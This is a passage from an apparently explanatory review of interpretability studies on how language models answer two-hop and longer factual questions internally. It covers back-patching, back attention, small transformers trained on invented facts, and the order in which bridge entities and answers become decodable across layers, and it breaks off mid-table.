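The bridge appears later for wrong answers in four of the six models, mostly by small margins. The study gives no standard errors, but if the layer where the bridge first appears has a standard deviation of 6 across questions, the difference in means between groups of about 200 and 150 questions has a standard error of roughly 0.65 layers. The difference of 0.2 layers in LLaMA 2 7B could then easily be due to chance, while the difference of 3.0 in LLaMA 3 8B would be well outside what chance would explain. Biran and colleagues use LLaMA 3 8B, which shows the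 strongest effect of the six, to illustrate the pattern in the main text's plot.

Movement starts earlier for wrong answers in five of the six models, sometimes by a wide margin. But the attention test used a looser criterion for these questions. Any change in the generated text counted, whereas for questions the model had answered correctly, blocking attention had to make the answer wrong. A looser criterion will usually be met at an earlier layer, so the gap may have nothing to do with how the model fails.

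The models show little sign of extracting their answers earlier when they fail. In failed cases, the answer reached the top at an earlier layer in only two of the six models for attention updates, and in three for MLP updates.

The table also shows that a missing bridge rarely explains failure. In LLaMA 3 8B, Patchscopes found the bridge at the first-hop position in 46% of questions, whether the model answered correctly or not. It found the target at the last position in 74% of the questions the model got right and 40% of those it got wrong. This gap is partly inevitable, since a model that is about to write "Yoko Ono" must represent her name at the last position in some form. In the 40% of wrong answers where Patchscopes found the target, either the target was decodable but the model wrote something else, or the second run of Patchscopes supplied it.

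### Back-patching

To test their explanation of the failures more directly, Biran and colleagues gave the model a second chance to use its early layers:

1. Run the prompt and record the hidden state at one position after a source layer, for example layer 20.
2. Run the same prompt again and put that state back at the same position after an earlier target layer, for example layer 8.
3. Run the remaining layers and let the model write its answer.

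In a 32-layer model, the state has then passed through 20 layers in the first run and 24 in the second, 44 in total. If the state at "is" represented Lennon by layer 20, layers 9 to 20 can look up his wife in the second run. The procedure doesn't require the researcher to know the bridge entity, and at the last position it doesn't depend on the structure of the prompt.

They tried this separately at the first-hop position and at the last position. They counted a question as corrected if any pair of source and target layers produced the right answer. A model with L layers has L(L − 1)/2 such pairs.

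| Model | Pairs of layers | Wrong answers corrected at first-hop position | Wrong answers corrected at last position |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2 7B | 496 | 41% | 42% |
| LLaMA 2 13B | 780 | 32% | 36% |
| LLaMA 3 8B | 496 | 39% | 47% |
| LLaMA 3 70B | 3,160 | 57% | 58% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 496 | 66% | 56% |
| Pythia 12B | 630 | 63% | 62% |

These figures are upper bounds on what back-patching could achieve, because no one would know in advance which pair to use for a given question. They also include an unknown number of accidental corrections. If each of 496 pairs had an independent chance of about 0.11% of producing the right answer by accident, 41% of questions would count as corrected. Since real attempts are not independent, the chance per pair would have to be higher to reach that figure. But in many of these questions the right answer, such as "Yoko Ono", may already rank second, and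 then almost any disturbance could move it to first.

The models kept 100% of their correct answers, but only in the sense that at least one of the 496 pairs left each answer intact. This criterion is easy to meet, since moving a state down by a single layer may change almost nothing. A pair that corrects many wrong answers might also spoil many right ones.

In the LLaMA models, back-patching works better at the last position than at the first-hop position, and Biran and colleagues take this as a sign that failures arise mainly at the last position. The difference is 31 of 371 questions in LLaMA 3 8B, but only 5 of 351 in LLaMA 2 7B and 3 of 595 in LLaMA 3 70B. In both Pythia models, back-patching works better at the first-hop position.

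The locations of the successful pairs are more informative than the totals. In LLaMA 2 13B, back-patching at the first-hop position succeeds mostly with source layers in the lower part of the model, and never with high target layers. At the last position, it succeeds mostly with high source layers and low target layers. It isn't obvious that random disturbances would produce these different patterns. However, the plots show each pair's share of all successes, not the percentage of questions it corrects, so they don't show how well the best single pair would do.

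Several controls would show how much of the effect is chance:

- Choose the best pair on half of the questions and test it on the other half, including questions that the model originally got right.
- Insert noise of the same size, or states from unrelated prompts, at the same layers.
- Copy states forward, from an earlier layer to a later one, which allows the same number of attempts but gives the model fewer layers instead of more.
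- Count how often back-patching produces a particular wrong answer of the same kind, such as the wife of another Beatle.

An effect well above chance would still have two possible explanations. The early layers may store facts that the later ones lack, or the model may benefit from more layers of any kind. A researcher could compare pairs of source and target layers that add the same number of layers, such as 28 to 16 and 16 to 4. Better results with lower target layers would favour the first explanation, provided the source states contained the bridge equally often.

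Biran and colleagues acknowledge that their decoding methods are approximations, that they follow one pathway although others probably exist, and that they don't trace how the model uses the two relations. They also acknowledge that back-patching isn't a practical way to answer questions, and they expect written reasoning to work far better. They argue that their experiments give lower bounds, because a decoder can miss an entity that is present. That is true only if false hits are rarer than misses, and establishing this would require the missing controls.

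### Later evidence on the "too late" explanation

Some later work supports the order that Biran and colleagues propose. *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning* describes interventions on models trained to answer questions of up to four hops. The answer depended on the earlier entities at shallower layers and on the later ones at deeper layers. But these models had learned the task from many multi-hop examples, so they may follow this order more consistently than an ordinary language model does.

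Zhang and colleagues found evidence in small transformers that upper layers can be unable to carry out the second hop. After ordinary training, they trained only the upper layers on the single facts that the model could not use as second hops, supplying the entity and relation as hidden states instead of tokens. Accuracy on the failed two-hop questions rose substantially, although this training included no two-hop questions. The lower layers had not changed and the bridge appeared no earlier than before, so the upper layers had been the obstacle.

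They also built a looped model, which runs the same block of layers twice. Its second pass resembles back-patching at every position, except that the model is trained to work this way. In the symbolic setting, it answered 97% of questions whose second fact had never served as a second hop in training, and 84% when neither fact had appeared in a two-hop training question. With text based on Wikidata, the scores were 79% and 66%. This is good evidence that letting a small model reuse its early layers can solve the problem. A large pretrained model has seen many of its facts in far more varied contexts, so its upper layers may not be limited in the same way.

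Liu and colleagues propose that shallow MLPs recall many related facts at once, including those needed for later hops, and that deeper attention layers select the answer from them, so the hops need not happen in a fixed order. A model that stores both facts can then fail because it recalls too little when given the full question or because it selects the wrong item. On this view, back-patching might help by running recall in the shallow layers again, even if the bridge had not arrived too late. The success rates alone can't distinguish this explanation from the late-bridge one.

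### Failures at the relation position

Yu, Belinkov and Ananiadou (2025), in *Back Attention*, studied prompts that name the source entity first, such as "Mozart's mother's spouse is".

Their method, logit flow, divides the output of each sublayer into many small vectors, which they call neurons. For a neuron v that is added to a state h, its importance for the predicted token s is

importance = log p(s | h + v) − log p(s | h)

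where p is the probability given by a vocabulary projection. A neuron that raises "Leopold" from 1% to 2% has an importance of log 2, or about 0.69. This works best in deep layers. For shallow MLP neurons, which seldom promote the answer directly, they measured how strongly each one activates the 300 most important attention neurons above it. Adding up the scores by layer and position gives a map of where the prediction comes from.

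On single facts in LLaMA 2 7B, the map shows two stages of processing. At the name, layers 7 to 20 add general information about the entity. At the relation and the last position, layers 20 to 31 combine this information with the relation. For example, at "Mozart's", his mother Maria does not score clearly higher than his father Leopold at any layer. At "mother" and the last position, the gap between their scores starts to grow around layer 19 or 20.

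They then examined 568 two-hop questions in which all three entities are people. The correct answer came out ahead in 52.3% of them, the bridge entity in 42.4%, and the result of applying only the second relation to the source entity, such as Mozart's wife Constanze, in 5.3%. These shares total 100%, so they probably show which of the three names scored highest, not everything the model might have written. Because the bridge and the answer are both people, they are more likely to compete than a country and its capital.

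When the model favoured the bridge entity, the first relation's position ("mother") had more influence on the prediction. Activation patching gave these shares of the total effect:

| Model | Share at first relation: answer correct | Share at first relation: bridge given instead |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2 7B | 1.7% | 5.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.0% | 18.0% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 11.2% | 21.5% |

Yu and colleagues explain this through the causal mask. The state at "mother" is the same in "Mozart's mother is" and "Mozart's mother's spouse is", because it can't depend on later tokens. In both prompts, the upper layers at that position prepare to output "Maria". If the last position reads that state at layer 28, the state strongly promotes "Maria". Layers 28 to 31 can still add some support for her husband, "Leopold", but the layers that normally retrieve general information about her come earlier, so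 "Leopold" gains only a little, and less than "Maria".

Yu and colleagues describe this as partial agreement with the "too late" hypothesis. In both accounts, the bridge entity reaches the last position after some of the useful layers. But in theirs, the second hop still begins, and the model fails because the bridge entity's own name outweighs the result. Their account also explains why models so often answer with the bridge entity, whereas a lack of knowledge in the upper layers does not.

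The comparison has a weakness because logit flow traces the token the model predicted, which is "Leopold" in the correct cases and "Maria" in the others. More support for "Maria" would naturally appear at "mother" even if reading that position did not cause the error. Tracing "Leopold" in both groups would be fairer. A more direct test would remove only the component that promotes "Maria" from what the last position reads in the upper layers. If the model then answered "Leopold", competition between the names would be the main problem. If it still failed, the second hop was probably too weak.

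### Back attention

The remedy that Yu and colleagues propose is a trained connection from higher layers to a lower one. The model first runs normally and keeps the hidden states from every layer. An additional attention sublayer then computes

B = softmax(q · k / √d) · v, followed by an output matrix

In back attention, q comes from the states at a low layer, while k and v come from the states at higher layers. The model adds the output, B, to the input of the low layer and runs the layers above it again. Unlike back-patching, which replaces one state with another from the same position and requires someone to choose the layers, back attention learns which positions and layers to read and adds the result to the existing state. The researchers estimate that it takes about 1.8 times as much computation per token, which is consistent with a 32-layer model repeating all but its first six layers.

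To choose the low layer, they trained back attention at each layer of the original LLaMA 7B on sums of three numbers, keeping the model's own weights fixed. Layer 6 worked best and raised accuracy from 67.1% to 93.2%. They then used layer 6 in five other models and trained on several tasks, including 3,484 questions from the dataset of Biran and colleagues:

| Model | Two-hop accuracy before | Two-hop accuracy with back attention |
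|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 11.5% | 47.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8.8% | 42.7% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 6.5% | 37.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 8.8% | 40.1% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 3.9% | 34.6% |

In the Mozart question, the trained connection read from layers 27 to 30 at "mother" and wrote into layer 6 at the last position. The study's explanation predicts this, but it is a single example.

The gains are large, but the comparison pits a trained addition against an untrained model. Some of the improvement may come from learning the form of the questions or the kinds of answer they require. On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions, Llama 3 8B's score rose from 65.1% to 86.2%, which suggests that training helped with more than retrieving a second fact. A better baseline would add an ordinary attention sublayer of the same size at layer 6, train it on the same questions, and let it read only the states at that layer.

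Their smallest experiment has a fairer baseline, because all the models were trained from scratch on the same arithmetic task. A one-layer transformer reached 83.8% accuracy and a two-layer transformer reached 92.5%. A one-layer transformer with back attention reached 93.8% with only 56.7% of the two-layer model's parameters. Reading later states from an earlier layer can therefore replace a missing layer on this task, but the task did not require the model to recall facts about a bridge entity.

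## Checking the methods on small models trained from scratch

A researcher who studies Llama 3 can't check whether its training text ever linked "Imagine" directly to Yoko Ono. Training a small model from scratch on invented facts removes this uncertainty. The researcher writes every fact, chooses which pairs of facts are combined in the training data, and holds out other pairs for testing. If the model correctly answers a question about a held-out pair, it can't have memorised that answer. The researcher can also compare layer profiles for facts that the model was and wasn't trained to combine.

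### A world of 40,000 facts

Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, invented 2,000 entities and 200 relations and gave each entity 20 random facts, for 40,000 in total. Each entity and relation is a single token. If the dataset included Lennon, a single fact would read "Imagine performer Lennon". A two-hop question would read "Imagine performer spouse", and the model would have to continue with "Ono". The first relation is therefore at the first-hop position and the second is at the last position.

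They chose 5% of the facts at random and showed them to the model only individually. We call these isolated facts. The model saw the other 95%, the practised facts, both individually and combined in two-hop questions. In one experiment, the training data had 7.2 two-hop questions for every practised fact, or about 273,600 questions. That is roughly 38% of the 722,000 or so possible two-hop questions about practised facts, which leaves plenty for testing.

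The model had 8 layers. After about 14,000 steps, it answered over 99% of its training examples correctly, but it had never scored above 9.2% on held-out questions about practised facts. Wang and colleagues kept training it, and after around 50 times as many steps it answered almost all of those held-out questions correctly. Researchers call this delayed generalisation grokking. On questions that combined two isolated facts, the model still showed no progress after 2 million steps.

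The delay depended on the ratio of two-hop questions to single facts, and hardly at all on the total number of facts. With a ratio of 18, the model reached 96.7% accuracy on held-out questions before its training accuracy levelled off. At that ratio, however, the training data included about 95% of all possible combinations.

Wang and colleagues explain the effect of the ratio by counting what the model has to store. With a ratio of 7.2, a model that memorises everything must store 40,000 single facts and 273,600 two-hop answers. A model that looks up each hop separately must store the 40,000 facts in its lower layers and a second copy of the 38,000 practised ones in its upper layers, or 78,000 in total. Weight decay, a training penalty on large weights, favours the solution that stores less. Stronger weight decay shortened the delay, as expected under this explanation.

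The ratio is also one of the main reasons for caution in applying these results to models trained on ordinary text. Zhang and colleagues, who reused this design, put the minimum for grokking at about 5.4 and cite a ratio of about 0.5 for a widely used set of real two-hop questions. A model trained on ordinary text may therefore never get enough practice to learn a general second hop. The more varied contexts of ordinary text might also lead it to a different solution. The small models show which solutions a transformer can learn and what training is enough to produce them, but not which one a large model has learned.

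Using single-token names seems to matter less. When Wang and colleagues gave each entity a first and last name, shared with other entities, the model took longer to generalise but still did. A linear probe could then recover the bridge entity's last name perfectly from the state at the first-hop position after layer 5.

### Decodable before the model uses it

To find out how the trained model answers, Wang and colleagues examined 300 two-hop questions from its training set. They read the hidden states with the logit lens, and replaced states to see which ones affected the answer. At the first-hop position, they substituted the state from the same question with a different first relation, such as "Imagine producer spouse", and chose a relation that changed the answer.

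After grokking, the model answers in two stages. The lower layers look up the first fact, so the state at "performer" after layer 5 represents Lennon. The state at "spouse" after layer 5 still represents only the relation, and changing the song or the first relation doesn't affect it. Layers 6 to 8 then combine Lennon with "spouse" to get Ono. The model uses both stages even on its training questions, whose answers it had apparently memorised earlier.

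At the start of grokking, the same measurements clearly show a bridge entity that the model represents but doesn't use. The logit lens already ranked Lennon highly at "performer" after layer 5, but replacing that state rarely changed the answer. Wang and colleagues conclude that the model was mostly associating the whole question directly with its answer. During grokking, the bridge entity remained decodable while the effect of replacing the state grew much larger. A layer profile based on the logit lens alone would have looked much the same before and after the model learned to reason in two steps.

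The prompt format makes this almost inevitable. The state at "performer" is the same in the single fact and the two-hop question, as with "Mozart's mother". Since the model has learned to continue the single fact with "Lennon", the logit lens must show "Lennon" there by the last layer, whether or not a later position uses it.

The replacement test is also limited, because Wang and colleagues counted how often the answer changed but not how often it changed to match the new bridge entity.

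### Why isolated facts fail as second hops

The two-stage account explains the failure on isolated facts. Suppose that "Lennon spouse Ono" is an isolated fact. The model stores it in the lower layers, where it looks up single facts. No two-hop question in training uses the fact as a second hop, so the model does not also store it in the upper layers. When "Imagine performer spouse" appears in a test, the upper layers have no copy of the fact. Wang and colleagues confirmed that the states after layer 5 represent the bridge entity and the second relation in these failed questions as well, so the model lacks only a copy of the second fact in the upper layers.

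A second task, comparing two entities, for example by age, supports this explanation. It also requires two facts, but here the model generalised to isolated facts. The two lookups don't depend on each other, so the model can do both in its lower layers, where it stores all the single facts.

Zhang and colleagues tested isolated facts separately as first hops and as second hops. Their 8-layer model first learned to answer held-out questions in which both facts were practised. Much later, it learned to answer questions with an isolated first hop and a practised second hop. It never learned to use an isolated fact as the second hop, even after 3.5 million steps.

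Their logit lens results also point to layer 5. By that layer, the bridge entity has a high probability at the first-hop position. After it, the probability of the second relation at the last position starts to fall and the probability of the target entity starts to rise. They chose layer 5 because the second hop begins just after it, so the bridge entity must be ready by then, though earlier layers may have written it.

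Zhang and colleagues found that at an early checkpoint, while the model was still memorising, the target was already clear but the bridge entity was not. This seems to conflict with Wang and colleagues, who could decode the bridge entity from the start of grokking. But they report its rank, while Zhang and colleagues report its probability, so a bridge entity that ranks first with a low probability would stand out only in Wang and colleagues' results.

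### Swapping one description of an entity for another

Zhang and colleagues then tested whether the model represents a bridge entity the same way when different facts lead to it. In our example, "Jealous Guy performer" also leads to Lennon, so they would take the state after layer 5 at "performer" in that prompt and insert it at "performer" in "Imagine performer spouse". If the model still answers "Ono", the two states are interchangeable.

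Early in training, the state at "spouse" might already contain a memorised answer, which would make the swap seem to succeed for the wrong reason. To control for this, they also replaced that state with one from a question that has the same second relation but a different answer. As another control, they inserted random noise at the first-hop position, which lowered accuracy.

At first, most swaps failed. States from practised facts became interchangeable as the model learned to answer held-out questions about those facts. States from isolated facts became interchangeable later, as the model learned to use those facts as first hops. Each kind of swap improved along with the matching kind of question, which is harder to explain by chance than a general rise in accuracy and swap success as training continues. This is good evidence that a first hop generalises once the model represents the entity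 in a standard form that its upper layers can use.

### What the upper layers learn from a single fact

The swaps show that the first hop works. To find out why the second fails, Zhang and colleagues looked at what layers 6 to 8 do when the model answers a single fact. They fitted a matrix W so that

h(8) ≈ W · h(5)

where h(5) and h(8) are the hidden states at the relation's position after layers 5 and 8. On held-out single facts, this prediction was almost perfect. By layer 5, the model has already found Ono at "spouse" in "Lennon spouse", and the remaining layers only convert that representation into an output.

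For two-hop questions, the fit at the last position was much worse at layer 5 and improved in later layers. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the upper layers must combine information nonlinearly, but the poor fit has a simpler explanation. After layer 5, the information about Lennon is still at "performer" and hasn't reached "spouse", so no function of the state at "spouse" alone, linear or nonlinear, could predict Ono. The test therefore doesn't show what kind of computation follows once that information arrives.

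Their attention test is more direct. They blocked attention in windows of three layers:

| Question | Blocked attention | Window in lower layers | Window over layers 6–8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lennon spouse | From "spouse" to "Lennon" | Accuracy falls sharply | Minor effect |
| Imagine performer spouse | From "spouse" to "performer" | Almost no effect | Accuracy falls to nearly zero |

The model reads the entity in its lower layers for a single fact and in its upper layers for the second hop of a two-hop question. General damage from the cut would not explain why the sensitive layers differ between the two cases. Training on "Lennon spouse Ono" therefore does not train the upper layers to read Lennon from another position and find his wife.

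### Repairs that test the explanation

If the upper layers lack the isolated facts, teaching them those facts should help with exactly the questions that failed. As described earlier, it did when Zhang and colleagues supplied the facts as hidden states, and their looped model, which uses the same weights for its lower and upper halves, also did well. They also tried feeding the ordinary input vectors of single facts straight into layer 5:

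| First hop / second hop | Ordinary training | Upper half also trained on single facts | Each half trained separately on single facts | Looped model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isolated / practised | Over 80% | 6% | 25% | 80% or 97% |
| Practised / isolated | Near 0% | Nearly 100% | High | 97% |
| Isolated / isolated | Near 0% | 4% | 15% | 60% or 84% |

In the second column of results, the extra training almost completely fixes isolated second hops, as the explanation predicts, but it ruins isolated first hops. Zhang and colleagues suggest that learning the same facts in two forms interferes with the standard representation of each entity. Training the halves separately recovers some of the loss. The looped model does best overall because a fact learned in the lower half is automatically available in the upper half. The preprint gives two sets of figures for this model. They may come from models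 of different depths, since looped models with more layers did better and a 4-layer one reached only about 10% when both facts were isolated. Wang and colleagues had already found that a model with shared weights can learn to combine isolated facts, though much more slowly than practised ones.

Sharing weights also changes how the model represents the bridge entity. Zhang and colleagues compared the state at the first-hop position after layer 5 with the state after layer 1 when the prompt names the entity. The cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for unrelated directions, was −0.003 in the ordinary model and 0.81 in the looped one. So the ordinary model represents Lennon very differently when he is the result of a first hop than when the prompt names him. Back-patching would probably fail in the ordinary model, because it requires early layers to use a state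 from a later layer.

### Teaching the model that Lennon is Lennon

Lin, Chen and Xu (2025) tested this directly in *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge*. They trained GPT-2 models on single facts, with no two-hop questions, then took the state at "performer" in "Imagine performer" and inserted it in place of "Lennon" in "Lennon spouse". The models failed to answer "Ono". They had learned "Lennon" as an output and as an input, but nothing in their training required the two to have anything in common.

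To address this, Lin and colleagues added training examples in which each bridge entity maps to itself, such as "Lennon Lennon", which they call identity bridges. After this training, the inserted state led to the right answer, and the model could also answer two-hop questions. With one possible first relation, accuracy was nearly 100% in models built like GPT-2, Llama, Qwen and Gemma. Accuracy fell steadily as the number of first relations rose to nine. When they kept identity bridges for only some of the bridge entities, accuracy roughly matched the share they kept.

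This looks like two-step reasoning, but Lin and colleagues argue that it is a shortcut. A much simpler model produces the same pattern of results. Each input token in that model contributes a fixed set of scores, and the model adds them up. Here is an invented example:

| Input | Lennon | Beyoncé | Ono | Jay-Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagine | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| performer | 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| spouse | −3 | −3 | 3 | 3 |
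| Imagine performer | 3 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Imagine performer spouse | 0 | −2 | 3 | 2 |

"Performer" raises the scores of all performers, "spouse" raises the scores of all spouses, and "Imagine" directly adds a point to Ono's score. The model therefore answers both questions correctly without first identifying Lennon and then looking up his wife.

That point comes from the identity examples, even though the song and Ono never appear together in training. "Lennon" has to give a high score to Lennon because of the identity example and to Ono because of the marriage. Training is biased toward simple solutions in which tokens share patterns of scores, so "Imagine", which also has to give Lennon a high score, raises Ono's score somewhat too. Without the identity examples, "Lennon" isn't trained to give Lennon a high score, so "Imagine" doesn't raise Ono's score, and Ono and Jay-Z would tie.

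Researchers who know all the training data can therefore rule out memorised answers, but not every shortcut, since a model can directly associate two entities it has never seen together. The insertion test doesn't rule out such an association either, because the state at "performer" comes after "Imagine" and could carry the song's association with Ono along with Lennon's identity.

In *Feature Resemblance*, Xu, Yan and Zhang (2026) prove a related result for a simplified one-block transformer. Under their assumptions about size and training, the model answers every two-hop question correctly if trained with identity examples, but does no better than chance without them. Training on these examples gives the source and bridge entities nearly identical representations, so what the model learns about Lennon also applies to "Imagine". In their experiments, GPT-2 scored 99.7% with identity examples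 and 0% without them.

Xu and colleagues' test prompt leaves out the first relation, so it corresponds to "the spouse of Imagine". Biran and colleagues use this kind of prompt to detect and remove shortcuts, so researchers studying pretrained models would discard what Xu and colleagues call two-hop reasoning. The theorem also doesn't mean that identity examples are always necessary, because Wang and colleagues' models learned to combine practised facts by training on two-hop questions instead.

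Lin and colleagues suggest that ordinary pretraining supplies something like identity examples, since models learn to copy and restate text. This may help explain why large models can answer some two-hop questions. But it evidently isn't always enough, because the pretrained Llama model that Balesni and colleagues tested still failed to combine two invented facts.

### Chains of up to four hops

*Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning* extends the approach to longer chains. Its largest data set has 500 invented people in five levels of 100. Each person has 20 relations, such as teacher or instructor, that lead to people in the next level. The researchers trained a 12-layer GPT-2 model from scratch on all the single facts and on increasing numbers of questions:

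| Hops | Possible questions | Smallest successful training set tested | Share of possible questions | Accuracy on held-out questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 40,000 | 20,000 | 50% | 99.9% |
| 3 | 800,000 | 200,000 | 25% | 94.6% |
| 4 | 16 million | 2 million | 12.5% | 100% |

When trained on 1 million four-hop questions, the model scored only 6.3%. The number of training examples needed rises steeply with each hop, even though those examples make up a smaller share of the possible questions. When the model learned four-hop questions, it correctly answered questions with combinations of relations and people that it had never seen.

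The researchers had used linear probes to find the entities from all four hops at the last position. To test whether the model used these entities, they replaced the hidden state there with one from a question whose chain differed in only one entity. Suppose the original chain runs from Jennifer through Robert, William and Anna to Paul, and the other has Helen in place of William. If the model represents William at layer 2, swapping the state at that layer makes it continue from Helen. It then applies the original question's next relation to the wrong person and probably misses Paul. If it has already reached Anna by layer 4, the same swap at that layer should not change the answer, because both chains include her.

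Such pairs are easy to find in an invented world where every relation is known, but would be hard to find for songs and singers. Later entities mattered in deeper layers. Changing the first entity mattered most in layer 1, and changing the second mattered mainly in layers 2 and 3. Pretrained models are less regular, as the target's early appearance in some of them suggested.

Depth mattered too. On a smaller data set, a 2-layer model scored 31% on two-hop questions and a 3-layer model 96%. On four-hop questions, accuracy was 38% with 3 layers and 95% with 5. The same paper proves that the number of layers L must satisfy

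L ≥ k / (8pdH)

for some sets of relations, where k is the number of hops, p the number of bits per number, d the size of the hidden state and H the number of attention heads. The proof assumes that attention doesn't depend on which person the question names. For a model with d = 768, H = 12 and 16-bit numbers, the denominator is about 1.2 million, so the bound says nothing useful about four hops. The measured accuracies are much better evidence that longer chains need more layers.

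### Why the bridge entity appears at different positions

These small models don't agree on where the bridge entity is, and only some of them match the pretrained models:

| Models | Order of the prompt | Where researchers found the bridge entity |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues; Zhang and colleagues | Source, first relation, second relation | First relation |
| Models trained on up to four hops | Relations in reverse order, source, "Answer:", space | Final space |
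| Pretrained models of Biran and colleagues | Second relation, first relation, source, "is" | End of the source, and later "is" |

Word order explains why the bridge entity appears at the first relation in the first format. The other two formats allow the model to complete every hop at the source entity. But in the models trained on up to four hops, probes did poorly at the person's name, and swapping states at the tokens between the name and the final space had no significant effect.

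The way these models learned single facts may explain this. Their training text states facts in the form "Jennifer's instructor is Robert". The phrase "the instructor of Jennifer" occurs only in questions, always followed by a question mark. Training therefore doesn't directly reward the model for representing Robert at "Jennifer". The model only has to produce an answer at the final space, where it can attend to the name and all the relations and has 12 layers to process them.

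Ordinary text, by contrast, often follows a description of a person with their name or another fact about them. After "the performer of Imagine", a writer may add "John Lennon" or mention his birthplace. A model that has already identified Lennon at the title can predict either more easily. This is a plausible reason for pretrained models to do the first hop at the title, but none of these experiments tests it. One could test it by retraining the small model with facts worded as "the instructor of Jennifer is Robert" and checking whether the probes then find Robert at "Jennifer".

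The decoding methods may also explain some of the difference. Biran and colleagues used Patchscopes, which can carry out the first hop itself, while a linear probe has no further layers to do this. Training probes at the end of the source entity in the pretrained models and testing them on unseen songs would show how much of the difference is due to the decoder.

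## When the answer becomes decodable before the bridge entity

If a model carries out its hops one after another, each entity should become decodable before the entity that depends on it. The prediction is easiest to see on a longer chain, such as "The capital of the country of citizenship of the spouse of the performer of Imagine is". This question has four hops, from the song to John Lennon, Yoko Ono, Japan and finally Tokyo, and three bridge entities. If L(e) is the first layer at which entity e is decodable, the order should be

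L(Lennon) < L(Ono) < L(Japan) < L(Tokyo)

The entities can be at different positions. The state at "is" after layer 4 can contain information from other positions only if they held it after layer 3 or earlier. So if the model works out Tokyo at "is" from Lennon at "Imagine", it must represent Lennon at "Imagine" in a lower layer.

In small models trained on many multi-hop questions, the bridge entity mostly becomes decodable before the answer. But in half of the pretrained models that Biran and colleagues studied, the answer became decodable earlier than the bridge entity at the last position.

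### Chains of two to four hops

Liu and colleagues tested the prediction on GPT-J and Llama 3 8B, using the MQuAKE questions for which a model correctly answers both the full question and each hop. They followed the Patchscopes procedure of Biran and colleagues and looked for each entity at the end of the source entity and at the last position. They call it layer-order inversion when the answer appears at the last position in an earlier layer than a bridge entity appears at the source entity. The table gives the average layer at which each entity first appears, with bridge entities that appear later than the answer in bold.

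| Model | Hops | Answer, at last position | First bridge, at source | Second bridge, at source | Third bridge, at source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 2 | 8.38 | 4.35 | – | – |
| GPT-J | 3 | 5.05 | 3.60 | **5.24** | – |
| GPT-J | 4 | 9.47 | 5.37 | 3.59 | 8.18 |
| Llama 3 8B | 2 | 10.11 | 4.61 | – | – |
| Llama 3 8B | 3 | 4.64 | 4.08 | **7.41** | – |
| Llama 3 8B | 4 | 4.24 | **5.61** | **5.59** | 4.06 |

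The answer becomes decodable before a bridge entity in only four of the 12 comparisons, none of them on two-hop questions. This inversion is clearest for Llama 3 on four-hop questions, where the answer appears at layer 4.24 on average and the first bridge at layer 5.61, though the third bridge appears slightly before the answer. GPT-J shows no inversion on four-hop questions, but its averages there come from at most 42 questions. Liu and colleagues conclude that inversion strengthens as chains get longer, but these averages support that only for Llama 3.

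Because each average may cover different questions, Liu and colleagues also checked, for each question in Llama 3, whether the answer became decodable before the first bridge entity. It did in 37% of two-hop questions, 46% of three-hop questions and 70% of four-hop questions. The 95% confidence intervals for two hops (31% to 43%) and four hops (61% to 77%) are far apart, so this is better evidence of a trend than the averages are. Although two-hop questions show no inversion on average, more than a third of them invert individually. The count omits every question in which Patchscopes missed either entity, which is 58% of the correctly answered two-hop and four-hop questions.

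### Broad recall followed by selection

Liu and colleagues explain the inversions with their account in which shallow MLPs recall broadly and deeper attention selects. In their account, recall builds up through the layers at one position, as it does for single facts, and also from one position to the next, because later tokens have more context. By "is", the model has processed "capital", "country" and "Imagine", which together may be enough for it to weakly recall Tokyo before Lennon is decodable anywhere. They compare this early recall at the last position to human intuition, because it can bias the final choice without being part of the reasoning steps.

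They express the idea as a sum over routes to the answer:

P(answer) ≈ P(hops) · P(e1 | e0, r0) · P(e2 | e1, r1) · … + P(direct) · P(answer | direct) + other routes

P(hops) and P(direct) are the probabilities that the model takes the step-by-step route or the direct one. The product has one factor for each hop, so it shrinks as the chain grows. Suppose P(hops) is 0.6 and each hop succeeds 80% of the time, while P(direct) is 0.4 and the direct route succeeds half the time. With two hops, the step-by-step route contributes 0.6 × 0.8² = 0.38 and the direct route contributes 0.20, so the direct route produces 34% of the right answers. With four hops, the step-by-step route contributes 0.25, and the direct route's share rises to 45%. This example shows how inversion could become more common with length, though it assumes that direct recall works as well for long chains as for short ones, which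 is doubtful.

The account is hard to refute with layer profiles because it fits either order. When the bridges appear in order, Liu and colleagues say the step-by-step route was the most probable, and when the answer appears first, they point to recall across positions. Support for the account therefore has to come from interventions.

Their noise intervention copies states from a disturbed run into a normal one. Replacing deep attention outputs at the last position clearly affected the answer, and the effect grew with the number of hops, as one would expect if attention selects the answer there. The results for early recall differ between the models. In GPT-J, replacing shallow states at the last few tokens did more damage than replacing those at the source entity, especially for longer chains, but in Llama 3 it did much less.

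No single model shows both an unusually early answer on four-hop questions and a strong dependence on the states where that answer appears. Llama 3 clearly shows the inversion on four-hop questions, but it depends relatively little on its early states at the last position. GPT-J depends more on its early states there, but its four-hop answers don't appear before the bridges. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their interpretation of early recall as an intuition-like signal remains a hypothesis.

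### Accidental hits in shallow layers

The answers decoded from early layers may not be in the hidden states. Patchscopes often produces random text from shallow layers, and Liu and colleagues note that common names, such as those of countries and cities, appear in this text by chance. When each layer is tried many times, these chance matches lead to too low an estimate of the first layer where an entity is decodable.

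Some entities in a chain would be decoded by accident more often than others. Chains often run from a particular work or person to a country, and then to its capital or language, so names tend to become more common along the way. "Tokyo" is much easier to produce by chance than "John Lennon". This could explain the order in which entities appear at the last position in Llama 3. On four-hop questions, the three bridges appear there at layers 19.4, 13.2 and 6.1 on average and the answer at 4.2, the reverse of the hop order. If Patchscopes makes 96 independent tries per source layer, a name that comes up by chance in 0.28% of them would first appear at about layer 4 on average, even if the states held no information about it.

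To reduce such accidents, Liu and colleagues measured how similar each generated text was to the question and discarded the 90% that were least similar. The global filter ranks all the texts in the dataset together, while the local filter ranks those for each question separately. Weaker filters changed little. The results for Llama 3 on four-hop questions were:

| Filter | Answer, at last position | First bridge, at source | Second bridge, at source | Third bridge, at source |
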